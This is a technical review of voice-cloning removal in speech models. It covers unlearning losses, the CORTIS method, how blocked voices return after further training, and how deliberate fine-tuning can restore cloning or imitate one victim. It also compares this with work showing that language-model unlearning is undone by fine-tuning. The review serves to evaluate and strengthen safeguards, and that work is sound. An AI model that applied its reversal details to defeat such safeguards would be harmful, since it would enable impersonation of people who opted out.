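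An accent helps to identify a speaker, but it also affects how the model pronounces each word. When Mistral gave Voxtral a French speaker's clip and an English text, the model produced English with a French accent, although Mistral had not explicitly trained it to do so. Any method that removed everything personal from the clip would change the pronunciation as well as the timbre.

The embeddings from Qwen3-TTS also apparently encode the microphone and room along with the voice. Ronacher tested whether they could pick out his voice in short stretches of a podcast. They failed completely when the reference came from a conference talk, but were right 98 percent of the time when it was 20 seconds from the same podcast episode. With the conference clip, ECAPA, a model built to verify speakers, found him in 97 percent of the stretches, so the clip did contain enough of his voice to identify him.

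TruS, the steering method from Lee and colleagues, modestly reduced voice similarity with little change to the words or emotion, so voice and words may still be partly separable.

The overlap is less of a problem for a model limited to approved voices than for one that blocks named people. The first model can ignore a stranger's whole clip, so the developer doesn't have to separate the voice from the rest of it.

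### Extending the unlearning loss to everyone off the list

The forgetting methods for VoiceBox suggest a way to train a model to ignore clips. Kim and colleagues call the set of all speakers S and divide it into the forget speakers F and the retained speakers R = S − F. Their F was a short list of people, and R was everyone else. With a set of approved speakers A, the two change places:

R = A and F = S − A

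The loss for named speakers then extends directly. Let a be an approved speaker, with real speech x_a and clip c_a, and let u be anyone else, with clip c_u. For the unapproved clip, the developer supplies replacement speech x̄, which contains the right words in an approved voice chosen at random. As before, x0 is noise, y is the text, m marks the hidden audio, v is the network's prediction, and w_a and w̄ are the blends of noise with x_a and x̄:

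L_approved = average over a in A of | m ⊙ [(x_a − x0) − v(w_a, y, c_a)] |²

L_others = average over u outside A of | m ⊙ [(x̄ − x0) − v(w̄, y, c_u)] |²

L_total = λ·L_approved + (1 − λ)·L_others

λ sets the balance between keeping the approved voices and ignoring the rest. The developer can't collect clips from everyone outside A, so training would use a large sample of people and rely on the model to treat others the same way.

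The main difference is in what the network has to recognise. A network with the lowest possible squared error predicts the average of the correct answers for each combination of inputs. In L_others, the developer chooses x̄ without regard to who supplied the clip, so the best prediction is

v*(w̄, y, c_u) = average of (x̄ − x0), given w̄ and y

The clip c_u doesn't appear on the right-hand side. For example, suppose the replacement is equally likely to come from either of two approved voices, one entry of the spectrogram is 0.8 in the first voice and 0.4 in the second, and the noise there is 0. At the start of generation, the best prediction for that entry is 0.6, whoever is speaking in the clip. As generation continues, the partly formed speech increasingly determines which of the two voices the model will use.

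The named-speaker loss requires the network to distinguish retained speakers from forget speakers, because the best prediction depends on the clip only for retained speakers. With an approved list, the network only has to recognise people who agreed to take part. If users select those people by name, L_approved can use the name instead of c_a, and the network doesn't need any information from a clip.

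This might also avoid the crowding that Lertpetchpun and colleagues blamed for their poor results with 100 forget speakers, because almost all voices get the same treatment and there are perhaps nine or 20 exceptions. Training also no longer reinforces the general skill of copying voices, because the extended loss, unlike the one in Teacher-Guided Unlearning, never rewards copying a stranger.

A low loss still wouldn't prove that the rule was gone from the model. The network could learn to discard the clip in its first few layers and leave the later ones almost unchanged. That would only suppress the rule, even if SIM for strangers fell to the level found between two unrelated people. Longer training might gradually erase the unused rule, but the loss doesn't require it.

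The loss would also stop VoiceBox from repairing noisy recordings of anyone not on the list. Training on named speakers largely preserved this legitimate use.

The idea may be easier to apply to a model like Voxtral, which doesn't need replacement speech with matching timing. Mistral trained it on examples made up of a voice clip, a transcript and a recording of that transcript, without aligning the text to the audio frame by frame. A developer could pair any stranger's clip with a real recording of an approved actor, which would avoid the computation needed to generate speech with a teacher model and any errors in that speech.

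Nobody appears to have published a test of such a loss on a speech model. Even Lertpetchpun and colleagues, who used a list of 100 people, tried to suppress only chosen speakers. A convincing test would use clips from people absent from the unlearning data, including telephone recordings and other languages, and would check that the approved voices still sounded as good as before. It would also need to measure how much further training it takes to restore cloning, because the loss doesn't measure whether the ability is gone or only blocked.

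### Training only on consenting speakers

A developer can avoid having to remove the ability by training a new model on only a few consenting speakers. Training on many varied speakers makes a model better at cloning new people, so the developer wants enough speakers to provide a useful choice of voices but too few to teach good cloning. The right number isn't known, and it probably depends on how the model receives the voice. A model that selects speakers by name isn't trained to copy a voice from a clip, however many speakers it has.

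The main drawback is that the developer would have much less training data. Kyutai trained its text-to-speech model on 2.5 million hours of publicly available audio. To match that, 50 actors would each have to record 50,000 hours, or 25 years of full-time work. If each recorded a more practical 40 hours, the developer would have 2,000 hours, less than a thousandth of what Kyutai used.

A model trained on a smaller collection can still sound natural in ordinary reading, because professional actors provide clean, consistent speech, but it is likely to lose more in range. Mistral says that Voxtral reproduces pauses, hesitations and changes of emotion, and actors reading prepared sentences would supply fewer examples of these than large collections of everyday speech. Supporting more languages is also harder, because each one needs speakers who can read it well. Bartlett describes Soprano, a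 model without cloning that has 80 million parameters and speaks only English, and presents its small size as an advantage because it can run alongside a language model on a home computer. Soprano can't be used to measure how much is lost by using few speakers, though, because it also differs from the large cloning models in size and purpose.

Some users want more than a short list of voices. Ronacher started with Kokoro, another small speech model, but switched to Qwen3-TTS because it supports cloning and he wanted his game to sound less like everyone else's. A developer could partly meet that demand by hiring more actors, but each added voice brings the training data closer to the variety that teaches a model to clone.

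A developer could recover the lost quality and make excellent approved voices by starting from a model that has already learned from many people. But the result would be a fixed-voice fine-tune like CustomVoice, with much the same ability to copy new voices left in the weights. For its latest speech generator, Mistral offers a service called Pro Voice that reproduces a person's character, emotional range and speaking style across languages from 30 minutes of audio. Thirty minutes is probably enough only because the underlying model has already learned how voices vary.

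Starting from a text model avoids this problem. Mistral built Voxtral's main network from the language model Ministral 3B, and Microsoft built VibeVoice-Realtime from another, Qwen2.5-0.5B. A language model has already learned a good deal about words and context, which may help it produce suitable intonation, but it hasn't learned to copy voices from audio. The developer could then train it to speak using only recordings of the approved actors. Both companies trained on many voices, so their results don't show how good the restricted version would be. A fair test would be to train the same network once on a few actors and once on a large collection of voices, then have listeners compare the approved voices from the two versions.

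Two related ideas come from work on making removals last: filtering unwanted material out of a text model's training data, and training a new model on an old model's outputs. The second could provide many more hours of audio in the approved voices, if the actors agreed to synthetic copies of their speech.

That agreement would have to be broad in any case, because an approved voice is a copy of a real person's voice, and anyone who downloads it can make it say anything. Kyutai's model page on Hugging Face recorded about 151,000 downloads in one month. An actor who later changed their mind could ask the developer to drop the voice from future versions, but people who had already downloaded it would still have it.

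## Whether a removal survives ordinary further training

Developers usually keep training a model after its first release to add languages, correct pronunciation and, if they accept opt-out requests, block more voices. People who download open weights adapt them too. Any of this training might bring back a blocked voice by accident. The most direct evidence on speech comes from the 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues, who trained VoiceBox to stop cloning several people's voices, one after another, and checked each time whether the earlier voices were still blocked.

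### One request after another

In Kim and colleagues' setup, requests arrive one at a time, and the company deletes each person's recordings after handling the request. It may keep recordings of retained speakers.

A company that broke the second rule could train the model at each request to forget everyone who had asked so far, but the training would take longer each time. Teacher-Guided Unlearning took 29 hours for one person and 87.5 hours for three on the same two processors. At that rate, the tenth request would take about 290 hours.

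The researchers started every request from the weights that the previous one had produced. The first speaker's SIM, which Teacher-Guided Unlearning had lowered from 0.721 to 0.164, rose to 0.612 once the method had blocked a second speaker. The share of the lost similarity that had returned was

(0.612 − 0.164) / (0.721 − 0.164) = 0.448 / 0.557 ≈ 0.80

About 80 percent of the removal's effect was gone, though nobody had tried to undo it. Training the model to block a third speaker likewise restored 73 percent of the second speaker's lost voice similarity. After three removal requests, the model still blocked only the most recent speaker.

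| SIM | First speaker, after request 1 | First speaker, after request 2 | First speaker, after request 3 | Second speaker, after request 3 | Third speaker, after request 3 | Retained, after request 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered VoiceBox | 0.721 | 0.721 | 0.721 | 0.674 | 0.866 | 0.649 |
| Teacher-Guided Unlearning | 0.164 | 0.612 | 0.603 | 0.546 | 0.180 | 0.582 |
| Sample-Guided Unlearning | 0.165 | 0.178 | 0.233 | 0.101 | 0.192 | 0.315 |
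| Teacher-guided, penalty on weight changes | 0.229 | 0.344 | 0.638 | 0.555 | 0.106 | 0.580 |
| Teacher-guided, selected weights only | 0.154 | 0.482 | 0.553 | 0.434 | 0.110 | 0.548 |
| CORTIS | 0.162 | 0.185 | 0.172 | 0.148 | 0.124 | 0.557 |
| CORTIS without projection | 0.162 | 0.200 | 0.334 | 0.397 | 0.120 | 0.546 |

Word error rates never exceeded 3.0 percent, so none of the low scores comes from garbled speech.

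### Why the first voice returns

Kim and colleagues attribute the return of the first speaker's voice to the retention loss, which keeps training VoiceBox to copy voices in general. The forget loss now covers only the second speaker, so nothing still trains the model not to copy the first. In other fields, training on retained material is a standard way to limit the damage from repeated unlearning, but here it undoes the earlier removal, which the researchers call catastrophic re-learning.

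The Sample-Guided Unlearning results fit this account. The first speaker's SIM stayed at 0.233, but SIM for retained speakers fell to 0.315, far below the 0.46 limit. The model could no longer clone people in general, so it couldn't clone the forgotten ones either.

A simpler possible explanation is that learning to block the second speaker overwrites the weights that blocked the first, regardless of the retention loss. Training with the retention loss alone, and no new speaker to forget, would distinguish between the two explanations. It would also be closer to a user fine-tuning the model for an unrelated purpose.

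Experiments on image models partly support the researchers' account. Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, made the image generator Stable Diffusion forget 12 artistic styles or objects one at a time. The erased concepts mostly stayed erased, but the model lost the ability to draw much else. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, found instead that erased concepts can return. They erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned it on pictures of other celebrities. When they used an erasure method called ESD, a celebrity detector recognised the erased people in 14 percent of images before the fine-tuning and 95 percent after it.

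The results probably differ because the later training in the first study consisted of more erasures, while in the second it taught the model to draw famous faces. VoiceBox's retention loss similarly teaches VoiceBox to copy voices.

Researchers have found the same effect in language models. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) showed that fine-tuning on loosely related text could bring back unlearned content, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports recovery from harmless data that contains none of the target material. But unlearned content doesn't always return. In a test with three successive unlearning requests, *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) found that one older method tended to relearn earlier content while its own method did not. *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (2026) tested five rounds of requests on a model that handles images and text,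 and later rounds only mildly affected the earlier forgetting.

Speech also lacks a baseline that these fields can use, a model retrained without the removed data. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), a study of databases of linked facts, compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the facts, after giving both the same further training. If only the unlearned model recovers the facts, the removal was incomplete. A VoiceBox model retrained without someone's recordings can still clone that person's voice, so the same comparison wouldn't show whether a voice had been fully removed.

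### Keeping the weights close to where they were

Kim and colleagues next tried two restraints that Lee, Mai and colleagues had used to protect image models. The first adds a penalty for moving the weights:

L = L_unlearn + λ·|θ_new − θ_previous|

θ stands for all the weights, and the bars denote the sum of the sizes of the changes. The second restraint trains only the 30 percent of weights that seem to matter most for forgetting the new speaker. The estimate of each weight's importance is the weight multiplied by its gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in that weight.

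Both preserved cloning for retained speakers about as well as plain Teacher-Guided Unlearning, but neither kept the first speaker blocked. The penalty seemed to help at first, with a score of 0.344 after the second request, but this rose to 0.638 after the third. This may be because the penalty measures each change from the previous model, so several small changes can add up to a large one.

The direction of a change matters as well as its size. Suriyakumar and colleagues proved that, in a simplified, linear image model, some of an erased concept must return if the updates from later fine-tuning overlap at all with the directions that represent it. Even when two directions are nearly perpendicular, at an angle of 84 degrees, about a tenth of a step along one is movement along the other. The proof doesn't cover a network like VoiceBox, but it suggests a remedy: removing the overlapping part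 of every update.

### How CORTIS protects earlier removals

Kim and colleagues propose CORTIS (Cumulative ORThogonal Identity Suppression), which combines this idea with a more careful choice of weights. It uses the losses of Teacher-Guided Unlearning and restricts how training can change the model.

It starts by estimating how much each weight matters for each purpose. The estimate, called Fisher information, is the average squared gradient of a loss, so it is large when a small change to the weight has a strong effect. CORTIS computes it for forgetting the new speaker and for preserving retained voices, and keeps the values from earlier forget speakers. It then ranks each weight by a ratio:

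score = (F_new + ε) / (max(F_retained, F_first, F_second, …) + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Suppose one weight has an importance of 0.6 for the new speaker and at most 0.2 for anything else. Ignoring ε, its score is 3. Another weight has a higher importance for the new speaker, 0.9, but an importance of 1.8 for an earlier speaker, so its score is 0.5. CORTIS trains the 30 percent of weights with the highest scores and freezes the others.

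Changes to the selected weights could still restore the model's ability to clone an earlier speaker. To prevent this, CORTIS saves gradients at regular intervals while it trains the model to forget each person, then uses singular value decomposition to summarise them as up to 40 perpendicular directions. Before the next request, it merges the directions from all earlier speakers into one set of fixed size, giving more weight to the directions that training used most.

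If the columns of a matrix U hold the merged directions and δ is the change that the training software proposes at some step, CORTIS replaces it with

δ′ = δ − U Uᵀ δ

This is the subtraction TruS makes with α = 1, applied to a change in the weights instead of to activations. With a single protected direction (0.6, 0.8) and a proposed change of (2, 1), the overlap is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from the proposed change leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the protected direction. The model can still learn to forget the new speaker, but only through weight changes perpendicular to the protected direction.

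### How well it works

After three requests, the forgotten speakers had similarity scores of 0.172, 0.148 and 0.124, all typical of two different people's voices. The first speaker had regained only about 2 percent of the lost similarity. In a test with five requests, the final scores ranged from 0.033 to 0.178, and no forgotten speaker scored above 0.198 at any point.

The requests also reduced similarity for retained speakers. Their SIM fell from 0.649 originally to 0.602 after the first request, 0.557 after the third and 0.527 after the fifth. The researchers describe the curve as nearly flat, and it stays above their limit of 0.46. But the final score is 19 percent below the original and also below 0.57, the lower quartile for real recordings of the same person. Five requests are too few to predict what would happen after 100.

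Without the projection, scores for the first two speakers rose to 0.334 and 0.397 by the third request, both above the 0.32 limit. Retained speakers scored almost the same with and without it, so the projection kept the earlier voices blocked without apparent harm to the retained ones. Even without the projection, CORTIS did much better than Teacher-Guided Unlearning, which ended at 0.603 and 0.546. The choice of weights may explain that, but CORTIS also trains for only 1,000 steps after the first request, instead of 10,000, and at a tenth of the peak learning rate. This gives the retention loss less time to restore a removed voice. The experiments don't show how much plain Teacher-Guided Unlearning would gain from the same schedule.

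The evidence that CORTIS assigns each speaker to separate weights is also weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. They divided the number of weights that two speakers' selections share by the number in either selection, and took the resulting values of 0.05 to 0.20 as confirmation that the selections are largely separate. But two random selections of 30 percent would share 9 percent of the weights out of the 51 percent in either one, which gives 0.18. So some pairs were well separated, while others overlapped about as much as they would by chance. By the fourth request some overlap is unavoidable, because four selections of 30 percent total 120 percent of the weights.

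Another test varied the number of directions saved per speaker. Forgetting worked with 20, 30 or 40, but SIM for retained speakers was 0.568, 0.476 and 0.557. There is no obvious reason for 30 to be much worse than both 20 and 40, so the retained score may vary by almost 0.1 from run to run. If so, the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The main tests also used only one order of speakers, and the speakers' voices were quite different from each other. Siblings might be harder to forget, because forgetting the second could require changes close to the directions protected for the first.

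CORTIS took 3.5 hours for the third request, compared with 29 hours for Teacher-Guided Unlearning, but its peak memory use was higher (49 GB compared with 31 GB). Most of the time saved comes from shorter training. The paper gives 1,000 steps for later requests in one place and 3,000 in another, but 3,000 steps would take more than seven hours at its reported speed of about 8.8 seconds per step, which doesn't fit the 3.5-hour total. The first request still needs 10,000 steps. If the method worked for 1,000 people, their requests would occupy the two processors for about five months at 3.5 hours each, compared with more than three years for Teacher-Guided Unlearning.

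The company has to keep Fisher values and directions computed from people's recordings, though not the recordings themselves. Kim and colleagues reject a rival method, which merges separately unlearned copies of the model, partly because it stores files derived from each person's data. A regulator could object to CORTIS on similar grounds. The rival method also did worse, with the third speaker still at 0.563, and it requires the company to keep the original model.

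Deleting the recordings also makes it harder to check whether a removal has lasted. The researchers could check all five speakers after every request because they still had test clips of them. A company that follows their rules has no such clips, so it would have to ask the person for a new recording or wait for a complaint.

### Fine-tuning for a language or an accent

People who adapt an open speech model usually want it to speak a language or accent better, and their training often also trains it to clone voices. To improve the accent of two open models, Chatterbox and CosyVoice 3, Kukanov and Chai (2026), in *Singlish, Can or Not?*, fine-tuned them on about 34 hours of speech from 50 speakers of Singapore English. Both models could still clone strangers when tested on clips of 42 other people. Chatterbox's similarity to the clip rose from 0.688 to 0.746, and CosyVoice's fell slightly,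 from 0.743 to 0.715.

Other projects train models for longer or more directly on cloning. Mesolitica made *Malaysian F5 TTS v3* by retraining all the weights of F5-TTS on 15,631 hours of mostly Malaysian speech. *Cross-Lingual F5-TTS 2* (2026) describes fine-tuning F5-TTS on pairs of a synthetic clip and a real utterance in the same voice. The resulting model clones voices more closely than the original.

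None of these models had blocked voices, so they aren't evidence that accent training revives one. Kim and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning of released weights either. But if their explanation is right, ordinary fine-tuning could restore a blocked voice, because it trains a model like VoiceBox with the retention loss and no forget loss. In their experiment, 10,000 steps that included the retention loss restored most of a voice. The user may also train on recordings of the blocked speaker without knowing that the person opted out.

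The outcome should depend on which weights the user trains. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) compares two ways of erasing Van Gogh's style. Fine-tuning brought the style back when it updated the same weights the erasure had changed, but not when the erasure had changed only the layers that connect the image to the text prompt. Suriyakumar and colleagues found something similar for UCE, an erasure method that edits only those layers. Training an adapter afterwards brought back none of the erased content, and training all the weights brought back a little.

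This suggests that accent training on StyleTTS2 would probably preserve the blocks if the diffusion model stays frozen, because Lertpetchpun and colleagues made all their changes there. Retraining the diffusion model in the usual way would again reward it for matching the style of the speaker in the clip. VoiceBox has no such part that a user could leave frozen. Training with named speakers and no clips, as Kukanov and Chai did in one version of CosyVoice, may carry less risk because it doesn't train the model to copy from a clip.

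The same reasoning applies to a model that ignores every clip outside an approved list. Fine-tuning it on many speakers, each with a matching clip, would teach it the skill that the developer had removed.

CORTIS doesn't solve this problem for open models. Its projection runs in the training software, and the published file contains ordinary weights. A user's software will update those weights in any direction that lowers its training loss, including the directions CORTIS protected. The developer could publish the protected directions for conscientious users to apply, but Kim and colleagues report that these take up several gigabytes even for a handful of speakers. Publishing them would also reveal which changes keep the voices blocked. The tests covered only short training runs, so no one has shown that the protection would last through training on thousands of hours of new speech.

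A user could therefore publish an improved Malay or Singlish model that again clones people who had opted out, without intending to or finding out. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask whether the original developer or the user is then responsible. The developer is better placed to prevent this, because the user has neither the list of blocked people nor clips of their voices to test with. Before release, the developer could fine-tune a copy of the model on ordinary accented speech and test again how well it clones the blocked voices, if it still has the recordings.

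## Deliberate reversal by fine-tuning

Someone who tries to undo a removal has advantages over someone who undoes it by accident. They can choose the recordings, start again from the downloaded file after a failure, and keep whichever attempt works best. How much work this takes depends on their goal. They might want to restore zero-shot cloning, or they might only want to imitate one victim, which requires only a model that always speaks in that person's voice.

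Fine-tuning a model to restore zero-shot cloning requires speech from many people, who need not include the eventual victims. Fine-tuning it to imitate one person requires recordings of that person and gives the impersonator only that voice. A removal could withstand one kind of fine-tuning and fail against the other, so a developer who claims that a removal survives fine-tuning needs to say which kind.

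### Adapting the model to one person

A short argument suggests that most removals can't prevent adaptation to one person:

1. Adapting a speech model to a voice is ordinary customisation.
2. It needs only recordings of that person.
3. A model that speaks well can usually learn another voice.
4. A removal that leaves behind a good speech model therefore leaves behind a model that someone can adapt to a victim.

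The first premise is easy to support, because developers advertise adaptation as a feature. The *GLM-TTS Technical Report* (2025), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, lists low-cost voice customisation among the main contributions of an open speech model with 1.5 billion parameters. PatientDesk AI built its Turkish model for telephone assistants and narration, and wanted customers to be able to clone voices without the company's help. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes software that serves many customised voices from one copy of that model.

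Published figures for the second premise range from about a minute of speech to an hour. Zhipu's developers ask for roughly an hour of high-quality audio. They claim that training part of the network then gives a voice about as similar and natural as training all of it, at 80 percent lower cost. Their early attempts changed far fewer weights and captured less of a speaker's style and emotion. Saygili and colleagues used 80 seconds of speech and 84 to 126 seconds of training on one A100 processor. They report that the resulting voice was much more similar to the speaker's than their model's zero-shot cloning. Training the same model from scratch took about 210 hours on the faster H200 processor, at least 6,000 times as long. Both sets of figures come from the developers themselves.

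The third premise has the weakest support, because both models could already clone a voice from a clip before fine-tuning. The figures for these models show how little fine-tuning a model that can already clone needs to improve at one voice. A model that has lost the ability, or never had it, might need much more.

Recording quality also affects how well an adapted model imitates a voice. *When Fine-Tuning Fails and when it Generalises* (2026) describes adapting NeuTTS, a speech model that also accepts reference clips, to six speakers separately. Speaker similarity rose with adaptation, but the final scores ranged from 0.455 to 0.820. Two of the three lowest scores were for speakers with noisy reference recordings, and the adapted model made the noise worse. Someone whose only public recordings are noisy phone calls may be harder to imitate this way than a podcaster with a good microphone.

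There is still good reason to expect the third premise to hold, because learning to speak seems to take much more training than learning a voice. A model trained from scratch has to learn which sounds go with which text, and this can fail altogether. A 1.24-billion-parameter version of Alania-2 hadn't learned it after 54,000 training steps, although a smaller version did. Any fixed-voice model worth publishing has already learned this, and most of it applies to every speaker of the language.

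If the premises hold, a developer can't honestly promise that nobody will make the published model imitate a particular person. A narrower promise, that the model won't clone a voice from a short clip, could still be true and useful. VoiceBox needs three seconds of audio to clone a voice. Eighty seconds is 27 times as much, and an hour is 1,200 times. Politicians have hours of clear speech online, but many private people have only a few seconds or none.

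Processing time is unlikely to protect many people. At the slower of the two Alania-2 speeds, adapting a model to 1,000 victims in turn would take 35 hours on one A100. If a model without cloning adapts at a similar speed, the impersonator's main difficulty will be finding enough clean audio of each victim.

### The recovery test on VoiceBox

Kim and colleagues (2025) ran what appears to be the only published recovery test on a speech model after voices had been removed from it. They list targeted fine-tuning among the techniques that defeat voice filters and anonymisation, and propose unlearning as a remedy. In an appendix, they test whether fine-tuning also defeats unlearning.

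The experiment fine-tuned the VoiceBox model on recordings of the ten people whose voices it had been trained to forget through Teacher-Guided Unlearning. One run used 15 minutes of speech from each person. The other used an average of one minute each, to represent a criminal who has only a short sample.

| VoiceBox model | SIM, forget | SIM, retained | WER, forget | WER, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
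| Unaltered | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| After unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Retrained with 15 minutes per person | 0.735 | 0.303 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Retrained with 1 minute per person | 0.162 | 0.226 | 2.8 | 4.6 |

With 15 minutes per person, the reversal succeeded completely for the ten people, with similarity slightly above its original level and speech as clear as before the retraining. The model also lost most of its ability to clone anyone else. Kim and colleagues therefore describe the result as a new text-to-speech model for specific speakers and say that the original can't be restored. That distinction is correct, but it doesn't protect the ten people, because an impersonator could still use the model to clone their voices.

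The run with one minute of audio per person did not restore any of the voices, and the researchers conclude that a criminal with a short sample could not feasibly recover one. This is encouraging for people with little public audio, but the run is weak evidence that the removal is what prevented recovery. The training was long for so little data. If each batch held 75 seconds of speech, as in the other VoiceBox experiments, 14,500 steps would have covered the same ten minutes about 1,800 times. Retained speakers' similarity fell from 0.631 to 0.226, so the training damaged cloning in general. The same training might have made the unaltered VoiceBox lose the ten voices too, but the researchers didn't run that comparison.

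They also did not train a model without zero-shot cloning, so their argument that the altered VoiceBox gives an attacker no advantage over such a model is untested. The altered VoiceBox might have needed 15 minutes while a model that had never cloned needed an hour, or the reverse.

The amount of computing needed is also uncertain. The successful run took 36,250 steps, a quarter as many as the unlearning. At the speed that Kim and colleagues measured in 2026 for Teacher-Guided Unlearning, that would take about 105 hours on two A100 processors. Ordinary fine-tuning should be faster because it doesn't need a teacher model to generate speech. The 2025 paper gives only the final scores, and the voices may have come back long before the run ended.

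Later work on speech hasn't filled these gaps. Kim and colleagues left recovery by fine-tuning out of their 2026 study and call it an important open problem. Lertpetchpun and colleagues list adversarial recovery among the extensions their StyleTTS2 study still needs. No later test appears to have been published, and nobody seems to have tried deliberate recovery on a second speech model or with more than ten forget speakers.

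### Restoring cloning for everyone

The 2025 recovery test provides little evidence about whether fine-tuning can restore zero-shot cloning, because its training data contained only ten people. A model that only has to produce ten voices doesn't need to keep a general rule for copying voices.

The accidental reversal that Kim and colleagues reported in 2026 is better evidence. When the first person's voice came back, retained speakers still had a SIM of 0.563, so the model could clone that person again without losing its ability to clone most of the others. The 2025 paper's claim that an attacker can't restore the original model is therefore too strong. The researchers showed only that one unsuitable set of recordings didn't restore it.

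The closest evidence for a model with no cloning ability comes from developers who added it on purpose. NVIDIA's *PersonaPlex* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2026) started from the weights of Moshi, a conversational model that Kyutai trained to speak in one consistent voice. The researchers wanted a customer-service agent that could take on different roles and voices, and they don't present their work as undoing a safeguard. They trained Moshi on 2,250 hours of synthetic conversation in which the agent's voice matched a short sample supplied at the start. Other open speech models generated the conversations, imitating voices from a pool of 26,296 samples. The researchers set aside 2,630 of these samples for testing.

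| Share of the synthetic conversations | SIM between sample and reply |
|---|---|
| None (Moshi) | 0.10 |
| 25 percent | 0.54 |
| 50 percent | 0.56 |
| 100 percent | 0.57 |

Roy and colleagues measured similarity with a WavLM-based encoder that looks like the one used for VoiceBox. If the scales match, Moshi's similarity score started at the level of two unrelated people and rose to the lower quartile for two recordings of the same person. A quarter of the data, about 560 hours, produced 94 percent of the gain. They didn't test smaller amounts, so the minimum amount needed could be far lower.

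Training PersonaPlex on the full set took six hours on eight A100 processors, or 48 processor-hours. In 2026, Kim and colleagues needed 58 processor-hours to make VoiceBox forget one person's voice with Teacher-Guided Unlearning. Giving PersonaPlex the ability to clone any voice therefore took about as much computation as removing one voice from VoiceBox, although the models differ and the PersonaPlex figure excludes the computation used to generate the conversations.

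The version of PersonaPlex that NVIDIA released scored higher still, at 0.65. Its training data included 1,217 hours of real telephone conversations, along with synthetic conversations that used only artificial voices for privacy reasons. An outsider who wants to restore cloning may therefore need few recordings of real people, and no recordings of the intended victims.

It is unclear whether NVIDIA's team revived an old ability or taught Moshi a new one. Moshi's earlier training may have left it with some ability to produce other voices, as happened with Qwen's CustomVoice. A model trained from the start on a few consenting actors would have no such ability to revive, and could need much more than 48 processor-hours.

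A second example starts from a model that could produce many voices but didn't let users choose which one. The model, from Kandinsky Lab in Moscow, has five billion parameters and generates video with sound from a written description. Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer*, added one small layer and trained the whole model for what they call a comparatively short time. They don't give the hours of audio or processing. On 674 test sentences from 30 English speakers, the model's clones were closer to the reference clips than those of five existing cloning systems, as measured by three speaker encoders. Lertpetchpun and colleagues used one of those encoders with a same-person threshold of 0.86, and the clones' similarity scores on it averaged 0.944.

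When cloning voices, the model was less accurate than most of the specialised speech models it was compared with. Its word error rate was 5.8 percent, against 0.7 to 1.1 percent for four of the five. But without a reference clip, its word error rate was 46 percent lower than before the training, and listeners rated its speech at least as good as the original model's. An impersonator might therefore gain cloning without ending up with a worse model, unlike in the VoiceBox recovery test.

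Mikheev and colleagues also used a public speaker encoder from Qwen3-TTS. A generator normally can't use the numbers produced by an unrelated model's encoder, but here further training taught it to. This weakens the case for withholding an encoder but doesn't refute it, because the model also received the clip through its own audio encoder, the kind of component that Mistral and ByteDance withhold. The paper doesn't report how well the Qwen3-TTS encoder worked alone.

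In both cases, experienced developers did the training, and Kandinsky Lab was working on its own model with its own training corpus. An amateur would probably spend more time on failed attempts, unless an expert had already published retrained weights.

### What happened with language and image models

Researchers have studied deliberate reversal much more closely in language models than in audio models. The early results are dated, because both the models and the unlearning methods have changed since 2024, but they are still the baseline that later methods have to improve on.

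Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test of whether unlearning removes information or only suppresses it. They simulated an attacker who knows some of the supposedly unlearned facts and fine-tunes the model on them. They then asked the model about the remaining facts, which nobody could work out from the ones in the training data. If the model answered correctly, the information must still have been in its weights. For facts that models had learned in their original training, fine-tuning recovered 88 percent of the models' accuracy before unlearning.

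*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) examined RMU, a method that disrupts a model's internal activations on dangerous topics. Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the model's hazardous abilities. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model biology, so RMU must have left the knowledge in place and blocked access to it.

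Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared a range of unlearning methods in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* and found that fine-tuning could undo the leading ones within 16 steps. That figure isn't comparable with the thousands of steps in the VoiceBox experiments, because steps can differ greatly in how much data they use and how much they change the weights. But it shows that the developers of those methods had reported success on tests whose results a determined user could invalidate in minutes.

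Results from 2026 are less uniform. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* still reports that fine-tuning on harmless data brings back what was removed, but in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* this depended on which weights the fine-tuning changed. The second result is less reassuring about deliberate reversal than about accidental reversal, because a person with the model file can try training different sets of weights.

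In 2024, Suriyakumar and colleagues took a Stable Diffusion model with some celebrities erased and fine-tuned it on other celebrities, after which it could generate the erased ones again. This is still the image result that most resembles voice cloning.

### Why a skill may not return in the same way as a fact

The language-model results show that a model can fail every ordinary test of an ability while its weights still contain most of what produces it. The same is very likely true of a VoiceBox model trained to forget a few people's voices. Reversing the removal requires undoing an exception to the model's general rule for copying voices, which should take less training than relearning a set of facts that the model no longer uses.

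The test by Deeb and Roger proves much less about voices than about facts. Suppose that a researcher trained an altered speech model on five of its ten forget speakers and found that it could also clone the other five. A similar result with facts would prove that the information had stayed in the weights, but in voice cloning the reference clip supplies the information about the person. A model that had lost the skill of cloning and relearned it from the five speakers would also be able to clone the others to some degree. The researcher would have to compare how much training the altered model needed with how much a model that had never cloned needed.

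Image models, like language models, have to rely on their weights when the prompt doesn't supply the information. If a user types only a celebrity's name, Stable Diffusion has to generate the face from what its weights store. If an erased face comes back after the model is trained on images of other people, the erasure was incomplete.

Training data is also easier to find for a skill such as voice cloning than for dangerous knowledge removed from a language model. Good texts on a dangerous subject may be scarce, but speech from thousands of people is easy to obtain, and almost any of it can teach a model to match a voice to a clip. Keeping the blocked people's recordings secret would protect those people from adaptation, but it would hardly slow anyone who wanted to restore zero-shot cloning.

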